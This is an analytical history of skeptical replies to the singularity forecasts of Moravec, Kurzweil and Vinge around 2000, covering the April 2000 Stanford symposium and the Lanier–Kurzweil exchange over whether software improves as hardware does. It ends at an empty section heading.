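# Skeptical responses to singularity predictions around 2000

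## The predictions that the skeptics were answering

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers had explored the idea for decades. Around 2000 it reached a general readership, largely through *Robot* (1999), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software. Both books put dates on their predictions, and many readers could expect to live to see those dates. Computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists and theologians wrote replies. The replies differ considerably, partly because the forecasts combine several claims that can be true or false separately.

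Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, so he was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

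A feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s makes this a singularity rather than just a very good invention. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work will also design better machines than people can, and those machines will design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. People can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the world, and he expected faster minds to have a similar advantage over people.

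Three of Vinge's four routes needed much better computer hardware, and he based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware up to 1993. Moravec and Kurzweil reasoned the same way but made explicit calculations.

### How much computing is a brain worth?

Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing, and the interval then varies by writer. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books in 1999, put the interval at two years. Kurzweil had used eighteen months in 1992. By the end of the 1990s, both he and Moravec thought that computing per dollar was doubling every year. Over twenty years, computing power grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every two years and about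 a millionfold if it doubles every year.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by counting its parts:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second at each connection = 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second.

He then found that in 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) could perform around 2 billion connection calculations per second. If that number doubled every year, it would grow about 8 million-fold in 23 years and reach the brain's figure in 2020. He calculated that an ordinary $1,000 personal computer would reach it in 2025, but he expected most computing to be neural by then, so he settled on about 2020 for a $1,000 machine. He expected Moore's law to end by 2020 because transistors could not shrink forever, but argued that another technology would then take over. He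 based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, his claim that any process that moves toward greater order, including evolution and technology, speeds up exponentially.

In an older column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) had used exactly the same figure for the brain but arrived at 2012, assuming that neural computers would quadruple in power every eighteen months. Over the next seven years, his estimate of the brain stayed the same while the predicted date moved eight years later. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time and rather little on the estimate of the brain, since with yearly doubling a thousandfold error about the brain shifts the date by only ten years. Kurzweil could therefore tolerate a large error in that estimate, provided that the doubling continued.

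Moravec's method was quite different. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he asked how much computing it takes to do the same job as a patch of nerve tissue, using the most efficient code that anyone can write. His patch was the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which does some processing of its own before it sends signals to the brain. It reports edges and movements in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. Programs for robot vision needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. That gives

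1 million regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This is 200 times less than Kurzweil's figure because Moravec did not propose to imitate neurons. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure holds only if programmers can find compact code that does the work of whole clusters of about a thousand neurons. Vision researchers had found such code for the retina, but nobody had found it for most of the brain or knew whether it existed.

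Moravec offered a second line of evidence from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on a general-purpose computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so such a computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the near-equal match consistent with the estimate. But the only reason to choose a thirtieth over, say, a three-hundredth is the estimate itself, so the match is weak support for it. Moravec acknowledged the uncertainty in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), where he called the step from retina to brain a risky extrapolation that would have to serve until something better turned up.

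Others suspected a much larger error. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day short of the brain by a factor of 10 billion. Doubling every year would close that gap in about 33 years, but Vinge did not assume that the doublings would last that long. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come.

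### The dates

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Yearly doubling from the 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 would get there in 2017, so his date left some margin. Robots would take longer to make full use of the power. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Moravec described a sequence that follows the evolution of animals. By about 2010, robots would have 5,000 MIPS and the mental ability of a lizard, and could vacuum and take out the garbage. Later generations would learn from reward and punishment like a mouse, at 100,000 MIPS, and then rehearse actions in simulation before trying them, like a monkey, at 5 million MIPS. Moravec expected robots to have human intellectual abilities by 2040 and to surpass people by 2050.

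Kurzweil's schedule was faster and much more detailed. He used the Turing test as a milestone. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Kurzweil made these predictions, among many others:

- **2009:** People commonly use telephones that translate speech, and most routine purchases and reservations take place between a person and a simulated one.
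- **2019:** A $1,000 device roughly equals the human brain in computing power. There are widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, but knowledgeable observers do not accept the tests as valid.
- **2029:** $1,000 buys the power of a thousand brains. Computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, although some people still dispute that machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity. Machines claim to be conscious, and most people accept the claim.
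- **2099:** Humans who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also set out a case for superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. Like the other two men, he worked from estimates of the brain's processing power.

### What computers could do in 2000

Readers who compared these dates with what their own computers could do had some reason to laugh. Computers of the time did a few difficult things very well. Besides Deep Blue's win at chess, a program called EQP had proved an algebra conjecture in 1996 that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Dictation software could transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of 60,000 words, and Kurzweil, who had worked on such software himself, claimed it was about as accurate as a human typist. In 1995 an experimental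 car from Carnegie Mellon had crossed the United States, doing more than 95 percent of the driving itself.

Computers in 1999 could do little outside such specialities. Kurzweil himself wrote that none could describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a movie, tie a pair of shoelaces or recognise humour, and he thought that telling a dog from a cat was just becoming feasible. Research robots could map an office corridor and travel along it, but they typically got lost or stuck about once a day. The best sometimes ran for several days without failing, according to Moravec, but industrial customers wanted six months. Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide, most of which followed wires under the floor.

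Moravec's forecast depends heavily on his explanation for this poor showing. Computing had become vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories had moved to cheaper and cheaper machines over the same period, from supercomputers down to desktop workstations. The power available to a single AI program had therefore stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which he estimated was barely enough for an insect, and had begun to climb only since 1990. On this account, the field had hardly been tried yet, so its record was weak evidence about its prospects. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, had held the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, falling computer prices cannot be used to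 predict when those breakthroughs will come.

### Four claims in one forecast

It helps to separate the forecasts' claims before turning to the critics, because an argument can refute one claim without affecting another.

One claim is about **capability**, meaning what a system can do, judged from its performance. The claim is that machines will do all the intellectual work that people do, and then do it better. A machine that can do this work counts as human-level AI, whatever it is like inside. Vinge's singularity requires only this capability and Good's feedback loop, and a machine doesn't need to feel anything to design its successor.

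A separate claim is that the machines will be **conscious**, meaning that they will have experiences. The phrase "strong AI" is confusing here because it has two senses. Searle uses it for the thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind, while many other writers use it to mean AI with human-level capabilities. One can accept strong AI in one sense and reject it in the other. Searle came close to doing so in his review, where he still objected after assuming for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil expected of them.

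The forecasters were less definite about consciousness than their critics sometimes supposed. Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would believe them, which could happen even if the machines felt nothing. He called the question of whether they would really be conscious difficult even to pose. Moravec saw less of a problem. He treated performance as the evidence for a mind, and thought that once machines could converse as intelligently as any human on any subject, it would be self-evident that they had minds.

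Another claim was that **people can become software**. Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a brain's structure and activity on a computer, and it is called uploading when the copy is meant to continue a particular person. (Kurzweil often called this "downloading.") Uploading requires more than machine consciousness, since a conscious copy might still be somebody else. Kurzweil saw this difficulty. In his example, the man in the computer remembers growing up in Brooklyn and walking into the scanner, and insists that he is the same man, but the man who walked out of the scanner regards him as an impostor. Kurzweil still expected people to upload in large numbers and wrote that "we will be software, not hardware," a line that Searle quoted against him.

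The last prediction, about **timing**, was that all this would happen within decades. Someone can believe that the brain is a machine and that engineers will one day build its equal, but still think that day is centuries away. Moravec acknowledged that many experienced AI researchers thought so. Computing prices can at most indicate when sufficient hardware will arrive. Kurzweil agreed that hardware with the brain's capacity would not automatically have its flexibility, and proposed to get some of the missing software by scanning brains and copying their circuits. Vinge expected so many false starts with the software that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had far surpassed the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil remarked that many observers already accepted his hardware forecast, and that whether the software would be there was more controversial.

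## The Stanford symposium of April 2000

Kurzweil and Moravec defended their forecasts before other scientists on Saturday, April 1, 2000, at a Stanford University symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized and moderated it. Seven Stanford bodies sponsored it, including the departments of computer science and philosophy. Three days beforehand, the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list under the title *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, along with a warning from the director of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, that "things may get a bit heated".

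Besides Kurzweil and Moravec, Hofstadter invited two main speakers, Bill Joy and John Holland. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Holland, of the University of Michigan, had invented genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding and selecting candidate solutions. The panel also included John Koza, who had extended Holland's idea to whole computer programs; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine; Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher; and Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence.

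Admission was free and the hall overflowed. An attendee quoted in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) estimated the crowd at 700 to 800. Spike Jones, whom Miller quoted in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, guessed a couple of thousand, including people who could not get in. Miller's post was part of a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other human limits. Several eyewitness accounts come from this list, mostly by writers who sympathised with the forecasters. The programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* began to put recordings of the symposium online in June (Tripathi, *14.0069 spiritual robots replace us?*, 2000). The recordings settle some of the points on which the accounts differ.

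Joy criticised Kurzweil and Moravec but largely believed their predictions. Joy (2000) had written in *Wired* that sentient robots had always seemed like science fiction to him until he met Kurzweil, who gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. At Stanford he argued that society should give up the most dangerous new technologies, because a single malicious person might use them to cause a catastrophe. Merkle wanted researchers to keep developing them, because people with worse aims might otherwise do so first.

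### Hofstadter's choice of panel

In the announcement, the organizers insisted that the two books were not the work of crackpots and that leading newspapers had often praised them, but called their scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". Hofstadter wanted experts to take the scenarios seriously for an afternoon. According to the attendee in The Integrity Papers, he also said at the symposium that he had organized it for selfish purposes, because he was looking for a theory that would make sense of scientific discoveries and human experience together. Afterwards he told the attendee that he had heard nothing new that pointed toward such a theory.

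More (2000) quoted an audience member who remembered Hofstadter saying that his real topic was "Who will be we in 2100?", which is not quite the question in the title. The Integrity Papers gives the wording as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", which rhymes and doesn't specify a century. If people copied into machines run the world in 2100, they may still count as "we", and then it is unclear whether anything has replaced humanity. The same audience member thought the discussion became interesting when Moravec turned to the philosophy of identity.

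Hofstadter admitted he had stacked the panel, but accounts differ over whom he had left out. One listener thought he meant opponents of technology other than Joy. Another thought he meant people who believe intelligence requires a biological brain. The second version fits the panel better, since Joy feared some technologies but apparently did not doubt that machines could think. It also fits the account in The Integrity Papers, which says Hofstadter wanted panelists who already assumed that systems other than brains might have sentience or at least mimic parts of it, and did not want to spend the day debating whether machines could be conscious.

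This ruled out Searle, among others, and some people would have preferred to start with that debate. *Spiritual Robots Symposium* (Callison-Burch, 2000), which announced the event on the technology news site Slashdot, also asked whether it was more fundamental to settle first whether computers could be conscious at all. But the choice had the advantage that the skeptics on the panel could not simply argue that only brains can be intelligent. They had to explain why engineers would fail to build an intelligent machine on Kurzweil's and Moravec's schedule.

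Hofstadter was a skeptic himself. Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008), in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*, asked him in 2007 about Kurzweil's expectation that people would soon live on as software. He thought it would take "Centuries, at least", but added that he did not know. He also said he would have lost respect for humanity if AI had reached its goal in just a few decades. This is a reason to hope that human-level AI is far away, but it isn't evidence that it is. He later changed his mind about the timing.

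### Holland's demand for a theory

Holland spoke briefly and challenged the forecasts more directly than anyone else on the panel. He said that scientists understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory, however fast their computers became.

He pointed out that software had not followed Moore's law. Kurzweil had told the audience that something like Moore's law did apply to software, which contradicted most people's experience of using it. When the discussion reached operating systems, Joy, who had worked on them, got the biggest laugh of the day. According to the *Wired News* account quoted by Broderick (2000), Joy said that their size seemed to follow Moore's law while their function stayed fixed. Davis (2000) remembered the answer as closer to "A bigger pile of the same crap", and thought that Hofstadter had asked the question. According to a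 report on Slashdot, Holland asked it.

Holland did ask Kurzweil why software should improve exponentially. Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools, meaning the programs that programmers use to write other programs. This is a thin answer. Better tools help a programmer to finish a familiar kind of program sooner, but Holland's complaint was that nobody knew what kind of program to write. Nor do better tools give any measure of software that doubles at regular intervals, as transistor counts do. (Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, built a whole essay around the poor state of software later that year.)

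Kurzweil had a better answer in his plan to copy the brain's circuits, which would spare programmers from inventing everything themselves. In his talk *The 21st Century*, he said that people think of machines as brittle and unemotional because existing machines are about a million times simpler than the human brain and body. He expected this to change as researchers reverse-engineered the human system. Holland could still reply that reverse engineering is a way of looking for a theory, and that nobody knows how long the search will take.

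Holland used the board game Go to show that speed is a poor substitute for ideas. Deep Blue had won at chess largely through the sheer speed of its search, and the accepted figures show why this worked so much less well in Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 250. A program that looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and examines every possibility must therefore consider

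35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion positions in chess, or

250⁶ ≈ 240 trillion positions in Go.

At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the chess search takes nine seconds and the Go search two weeks. Programs can skip many bad moves in both games, but Go remains much harder to search. If computers double in speed every year, a program that examines every possible move gains one move of lookahead every five years in chess and every eight in Go.

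Over a whole game the numbers become absurd. With 80 moves in a typical chess game and 150 in a game of Go, there are roughly 10¹²³ possible games of chess and 10³⁶⁰ of Go. But this can't be the whole explanation, because no computer could search 10¹²³ games either. Chess programs look a limited distance ahead and then judge the position they have reached, and simply counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go the pieces are all alike, and a group that looks safe may turn out to be lost much later. Programmers had no simple rule for judging a Go position, and strong players could not fully explain how they did it. So Holland's example was a good one for 2000: hardware good enough to beat the world chess champion was little help with Go. (A program did beat a leading professional in 2016, by learning to judge positions.)

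Holland also compared AI with fusion power. Governments had spent billions of dollars over five decades trying to make electricity by fusing atomic nuclei, which would have been extremely valuable, but they had made little progress. Holland blamed the lack of a sufficiently good theory. The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because a fusion plant is worth little until it produces more energy than it uses, whereas a company can sell a robot that is only slightly intelligent. Moravec's plan relied on this. In his talk he described a robot vacuum cleaner that people would buy before 2010, followed by robots with arms for fetching and scrubbing, with each generation creating a market for the next. Sales can sustain a field for decades, but they don't guarantee that its approach is correct.

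He also distrusted thirty-year predictions unless strong theory backed them. Moravec expected his robots to take thirty or forty years to develop, and said that the other speakers had roughly the same period in mind. Vinge had already remarked that this was an old answer. With a good theory, a forecaster knows what else could affect the outcome. Astronomers can predict an eclipse thirty years ahead because they know the laws of the Moon's motion and that almost nothing else affects it. Moore's law is a trend with no such theory behind it, and it concerns only hardware.

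Moravec had some evidence that hardware mattered more than Holland allowed. In 1979 a robot called the Stanford Cart took about five hours to cross thirty metres of a cluttered room, and mapped about thirty objects. By 2000 a robot with 1,000 MIPS could build a three-dimensional map of hundreds of thousands of points and update it about once a second. Researchers had also improved their methods in those twenty years, so faster processors do not explain all of the progress. An audience member countered that somebody had made a robot walk with only twelve transistors in an analog feedback circuit, while robots with powerful digital computers could hardly walk. Moravec replied that tiny digital computers would probably be cheaper in the end.

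Somebody also asked whether a computer from 2000 could run machine intelligence if its programmers had the knowledge of a hundred years later. Kurzweil and Moravec both thought not, because such a computer had too little memory and speed. But lack of speed alone would only make the machine slow. On Moravec's estimate of the brain, a 1,000-MIPS computer would need 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, to do one second of human thinking. On Kurzweil's estimate it would need about 230 days. If the memory sufficed, researchers in 2000 mainly lacked knowledge, as Holland claimed and as McCarthy had thought in the 1970s. Kurzweil and Moravec could have answered that finding the right program requires trying a great many wrong ones, which researchers won't do if they have to wait a day for each second of behaviour.

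### Koza's "brain second"

Koza had estimated how much computing such trial and error takes. His field, genetic programming, offers a way around the missing theory Holland had pointed to, because natural selection produced brains without any theory of how they work, and a programmer can imitate natural selection. A computer starts with a population of random programs and tests how well each one performs a task. It then makes new programs by recombining parts of the better ones and adding some random changes, and repeats this for many generations. In 1996, Koza and three colleagues had used this method to design electrical circuits, several of which other people had already patented. In one run, the best circuit of the first generation had only one working component, a capacitor, and the final circuit was a seven-stage filter that infringed a 1917 patent.

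Imitating people took much more computation. Koza said that he had repeatedly tried to evolve programs that could copy a tiny piece of human thinking or perception, perhaps as much as a brain does in a second, and that this had taken about 10¹⁵ operations, his "brain second". Accounts of his talk are unclear about which abilities he meant, but the number is plausible. For example, a run that tests 100,000 programs in each of 100 generations, with 100 million operations per test, uses exactly 10¹⁵ operations.

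Moravec's 1,000-MIPS machine performs a billion instructions per second. (The attendee writing in The Integrity Papers heard "10 mips", but Moravec says a thousand in the recording.) Counting one operation as one instruction,

10¹⁵ operations ÷ 10⁹ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds,

so a brain second takes about eleven and a half days. On a 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 it would take nearly four months, which agrees with Koza's remark that standard PCs needed months.

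Koza's figure is the total number of operations needed to evolve a program, so it isn't comparable to estimates of the brain's processing power, although it lies between Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. Kurzweil counted the operations needed to run something like a brain for one second. Nearly all of Koza's operations go into testing programs that the computer then discards, and the surviving program may need very little computation to run. A computer with the power that Kurzweil attributed to the brain would complete Koza's entire search in a twentieth of a second.

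Members of the Extropians list soon made a similar point. Bradbury (2000) quoted Billy Brown, who knew of an experimental computer being built for perhaps $100 million that would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Brown thought that AI researchers could afford that much computing power in about a decade, which would cut Koza's eleven days to one second.

Bradbury himself objected that training is expensive only until somebody has a result worth copying. He wrote that the materials in a brain cost a few dollars and that the expense comes from the long process of teaching it. Kurzweil had made the same argument at the symposium about his speech-recognition software, saying that once one program has learned to do something, anyone can copy it as often as they like. Every child, by contrast, must learn to talk from the beginning.

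Copying could keep intelligent machines from always being expensive, but it does not help anyone make the first one. If a mind consisted of a million abilities like those Koza had evolved, and a computer could evolve each one separately, evolving them all would take 10²¹ operations. That would take about 32,000 years at 1,000 MIPS but only 14 hours on the machine that Kurzweil expected to cost $1,000 by about 2020, so Koza's obstacle would be gone by then if Kurzweil was right.

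The abilities must also work together. Brown thought that researchers might evolve small components but would struggle to combine them, and Bradbury agreed that the interesting problem was the mechanism that chooses between the components' conflicting results. Random variation is also much less likely to get many interdependent parts right at once than just one. The later history of the method supports Koza on this point. Yampolskiy reviewed the field in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* and concluded that nobody evolves nontrivial software from scratch without human help, because it requires too much computation. That is a serious objection to breeding a mind from random programs, though a computer can learn in other ways.

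### Kelly's argument that machines would not replace people

Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, joked that he might be the only speaker to answer the question in the title. He took the question's key words one at a time, starting from the end, and finished by answering "no way".

Kelly guessed that technology tends toward doing everything that people do, but he expected this to happen through a million specialised kinds of machine. As an example, he took a calculator out of his pocket. It was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, yet so unlike a person that nobody felt threatened. He thought that engineers would produce a huge variety of equally foreign minds, and that meeting them would resemble contact with extraterrestrials. In a later written version, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he called them "artificial aliens".

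Kelly based his argument against replacement on biology. He said that a new species rarely replaces an old one and usually fits in among the existing ones, which is why the Earth has about two million species. Those that disappeared generally died out because of comets or internal troubles. People also tend to keep old technologies when new ones arrive. He therefore expected machines to fill many niches, including some that people now occupy, while people spent a century asking what humans are good for. In the end, he thought, people would be free to do whatever they liked.

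Moravec had drawn the opposite lesson from biology in *Robot*. He wrote that when a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials, because species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. Kelly may be right that such encounters are rare, but Moravec and Kurzweil were predicting one. A calculator threatens nobody because it does only arithmetic, but a machine with human-level AI could do the work of a bookkeeper, then a lawyer and a physicist, so moving to another niche would not protect people for long.

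In the written version, Kelly added that if people turned into robots by 2100, civilised humans would have lasted only 400 generations, the shortest lifespan of any species. But civilised humans are not a separate species, and *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old. In it, he also denied that robots would be able to do everything humans do, or even want to, arguing that people will build them mostly for jobs they would rather not do themselves. That would leave people with plenty to do, but the argument depends on what people choose to build, which cannot be inferred from the history of species.

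## The objection that software does not improve as hardware does

A few months after Holland complained at Stanford that software had not followed Moore's law, Jaron Lanier made the full argument. Lanier had coined the term "virtual reality" and founded a company to build it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the online forum Edge, Lanier (2000) attacked "cybernetic totalism", his name for a set of six beliefs that he thought many of his friends and colleagues shared. The fifth is that Moore's law will improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed, and the sixth is that computers will soon overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. He asked readers to judge his case about real computers separately from his more provocative views on minds and evolution.

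Lanier accepted the hardware forecast. If computing speed doubles every year and a half, it will double twenty times in thirty years, making computers about a million times faster. He thought such a machine might be a cheap consumer product, but he doubted that anyone would know what to run on it. Good's intelligence explosion begins only when a computer can design its own successor, and somebody has to write the program that lets the first one do so. Lanier saw no evidence that people could write it.

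He saw plenty of evidence that they couldn't. As a computing student in the 1970s, he had hated the UNIX operating system, and in 2000 investors had high hopes for Linux, which he regarded as UNIX under a new name. He suggested a reverse Moore's law, under which programs become slower and more bloated as processors become faster. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

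### Brittleness, old code and bottlenecks

Lanier's main explanation was brittleness, his word for software's tendency to fail outright when something is slightly wrong. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, whereas a bridge with one weak bolt still carries nearly its full load. Lanier had spent much of his twenties trying to make software without this defect, but "I ultimately didn't pull it off," he told Damien Cave in *Artificial Stupidity*.

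Brittleness also makes old code hard to replace. Other programs rely on exactly how the old code behaves, sometimes including its mistakes, so an engineer who improves it may break them. It is safer to leave the old code alone and build around it. As a system grows, more of it is legacy code, and its programmers spend more time reconciling pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. Planning ahead would help their successors, but it is slow and expensive. Lanier thought Moore's law made this worse, because companies hurried out new versions to use each new generation of chips.

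He illustrated the result with his own laptops. Around 1990, a program took about an hour to index all his files so that he could search them by content. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, the indexing ran overnight.

Part of the trouble, he explained, is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Suppose that the running time grows with the square of the problem's size, as it does for a program that compares every item on a list with every other item. A machine that is 1,000 times faster can then handle, in the same time, a problem only

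√1,000 ≈ 32 times as large.

If a program's running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, a computer a thousand times faster can solve a problem only ten times larger in the same time. If each added item doubles the work, as in a search through all combinations, the faster computer can handle only about ten more items, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

This is a real limit, but it probably does not explain the laptop. At Lanier's rate of doubling, a computer becomes about 100 times faster in ten years. If he also had 100 times as many files and the work grew with the square of the number of files, the hour would have become 100 hours rather than one night. Indexing twice as many files takes only slightly more than twice the work. His other explanation, that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks, fits better. If a disk holds 100 times as much and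 the computer reads it ten times as fast, reading all of it takes ten times as long, and a better processor makes no difference.

Matching the brain is a problem of fixed size, so steep computing requirements can delay the day when hardware catches up, but not forever. Efficient methods must also exist, because the brain uses them. In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) pointed out that the connections between neurons are at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, yet people think in real time because so many connections work at once.

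Steeply rising difficulty is a greater threat to the rapid self-improvement that is supposed to follow the first machine cleverer than people. If the difficulty of designing a better machine grows faster than the designers' ability, each round of Good's feedback loop takes longer than the one before. Lanier came close to this point when he asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or by nature. He thought that if the forecasts were at all credible, no question mattered more for the future of mankind. Machines cleverer than people could correct human errors, but a difficulty in the nature of software would slow them too.

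Lanier had only an analogy to suggest that the difficulty lies in software itself. Living things, like computer systems, have layers that change at different speeds, and he knew of no layer that could change both quickly and drastically. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Likewise, a programmer can quickly write a small program for a web page, but it will look much like others of its kind. He therefore doubted that a neural network running on Linux would one day have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Kurzweil replied that evolution does speed up. Its first steps took billions of years, the main body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands. He extended this series to human technology. But technology changes quickly because people design it, so its speed is little evidence of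 whether a blind search can be both quick and far-reaching.

Lanier expected that another twenty or thirty years of improving hardware and mediocre software would produce "a planet of helpdesks", on which almost everyone would work at keeping the computers running. He had elsewhere praised this as full employment by capitalist means. He also thought bad software would protect humanity, since designing a plague or a swarm of tiny robots would remain difficult and expensive. But medical advances would remain expensive too, and he feared that only the very rich could afford a greatly extended life.

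In the interview with Cave, Lanier sounded as if software could never catch up with hardware. He was more careful in his essay, where he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody had foreseen. The forecasters could answer him by saying what those achievements will be.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil thought that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a tendency of people immersed in today's difficulties to underestimate their field's future progress. His example was the human genome. In 1985, when biologists announced the goal of reading all of it within fifteen years, a year's work had covered one ten-thousandth. At that rate the job would have taken 10,000 years, but if the yearly output doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth year. The example shows that specialists can badly misjudge exponential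 growth, but the biologists knew what they were counting and how much remained, while nobody in 2001 could say what fraction of an intelligent program already existed.

He then argued that software had improved. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The user had to train it for three hours and pause between words. In 2001, $50 bought a much more accurate program that had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Vocabulary per dollar had increased 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every fourteen months.

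This record is impressive, but it reflects more than better software. The 2001 program ran on a processor that hardly anyone could have afforded in 1985, and its makers could charge less because they had more customers. Lanier had already granted that speech recognition was improving. The comparison does show that programmers had found a way to turn faster hardware into better performance in at least one difficult field.

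Kurzweil also said that programs for landing aircraft and monitoring hospital patients rarely fail. Lanier could answer that he had already accepted that software could be reliable "at great expense". Kurzweil blamed slow responses on users, who kept demanding new features that used up each gain in speed. He invited Lanier to try a day's work on a computer from fifteen years earlier.

His estimate of programmers' productivity is more revealing. He wrote that his teams of three or four people could achieve in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year to do 25 years before. Taking a few months as three, that is roughly 10 person-months instead of 144, a 14-fold gain. He put the doubling time at about six years, which gives an 18-fold gain over 25 years, so the two figures roughly agree. For the price-performance of processors he put the doubling time at about one year. Over twenty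 years,

software productivity: 2^(20/6) ≈ 10 times;

hardware per dollar: 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 times.

Hardware and programmer productivity both grow exponentially, as Kurzweil insisted, but by his own figures hardware grows by a factor about 100,000 times larger, so Lanier was right about the gap. A tenfold gain in programmer productivity also does not answer Holland's complaint that nobody knew what kind of program to write.

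The figures help Kurzweil only if abundant computing power can replace the scarce labor of programmers. He had in mind methods from his own field, pattern recognition, where researchers used neural networks, statistical models and genetic algorithms. He called these methods self-organizing because the programmer writes a fairly short procedure and the program then adjusts itself to examples or to the results of its own trials. Such a system can become very complex without a programmer specifying every detail. It is also less likely to be brittle, because thousands of adjustable numbers jointly determine its answer. A slight error in one of them usually changes the answer slightly or not at all, whereas one wrong instruction can stop an ordinary program.

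Kurzweil again cited the genome as evidence that a short procedure could be enough. He estimated that it holds about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetitions are removed, less than Microsoft Word, and that describing the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. The rest must come from growth, chance and experience. This is a good argument that the plan for a mind need not be enormous, but it does not show what the plan is. A genome also works only inside a living cell, which contributes a great deal of machinery of its own.

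Kurzweil didn't regard self-organization as an easy shortcut, and he agreed with Lanier that simply setting up a huge evolutionary search would get stuck. His plan was still to copy the brain's circuits, and he complained that Lanier had ignored it. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the result to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for producing detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions. He still expected sufficient hardware by 2020, but expected the software around 2030 and the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, it would increase about 29-fold between 2001 and 2030, so his date for the software depends mostly on brain research and self-organizing methods.

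### Brooks, Dennett and Dyson

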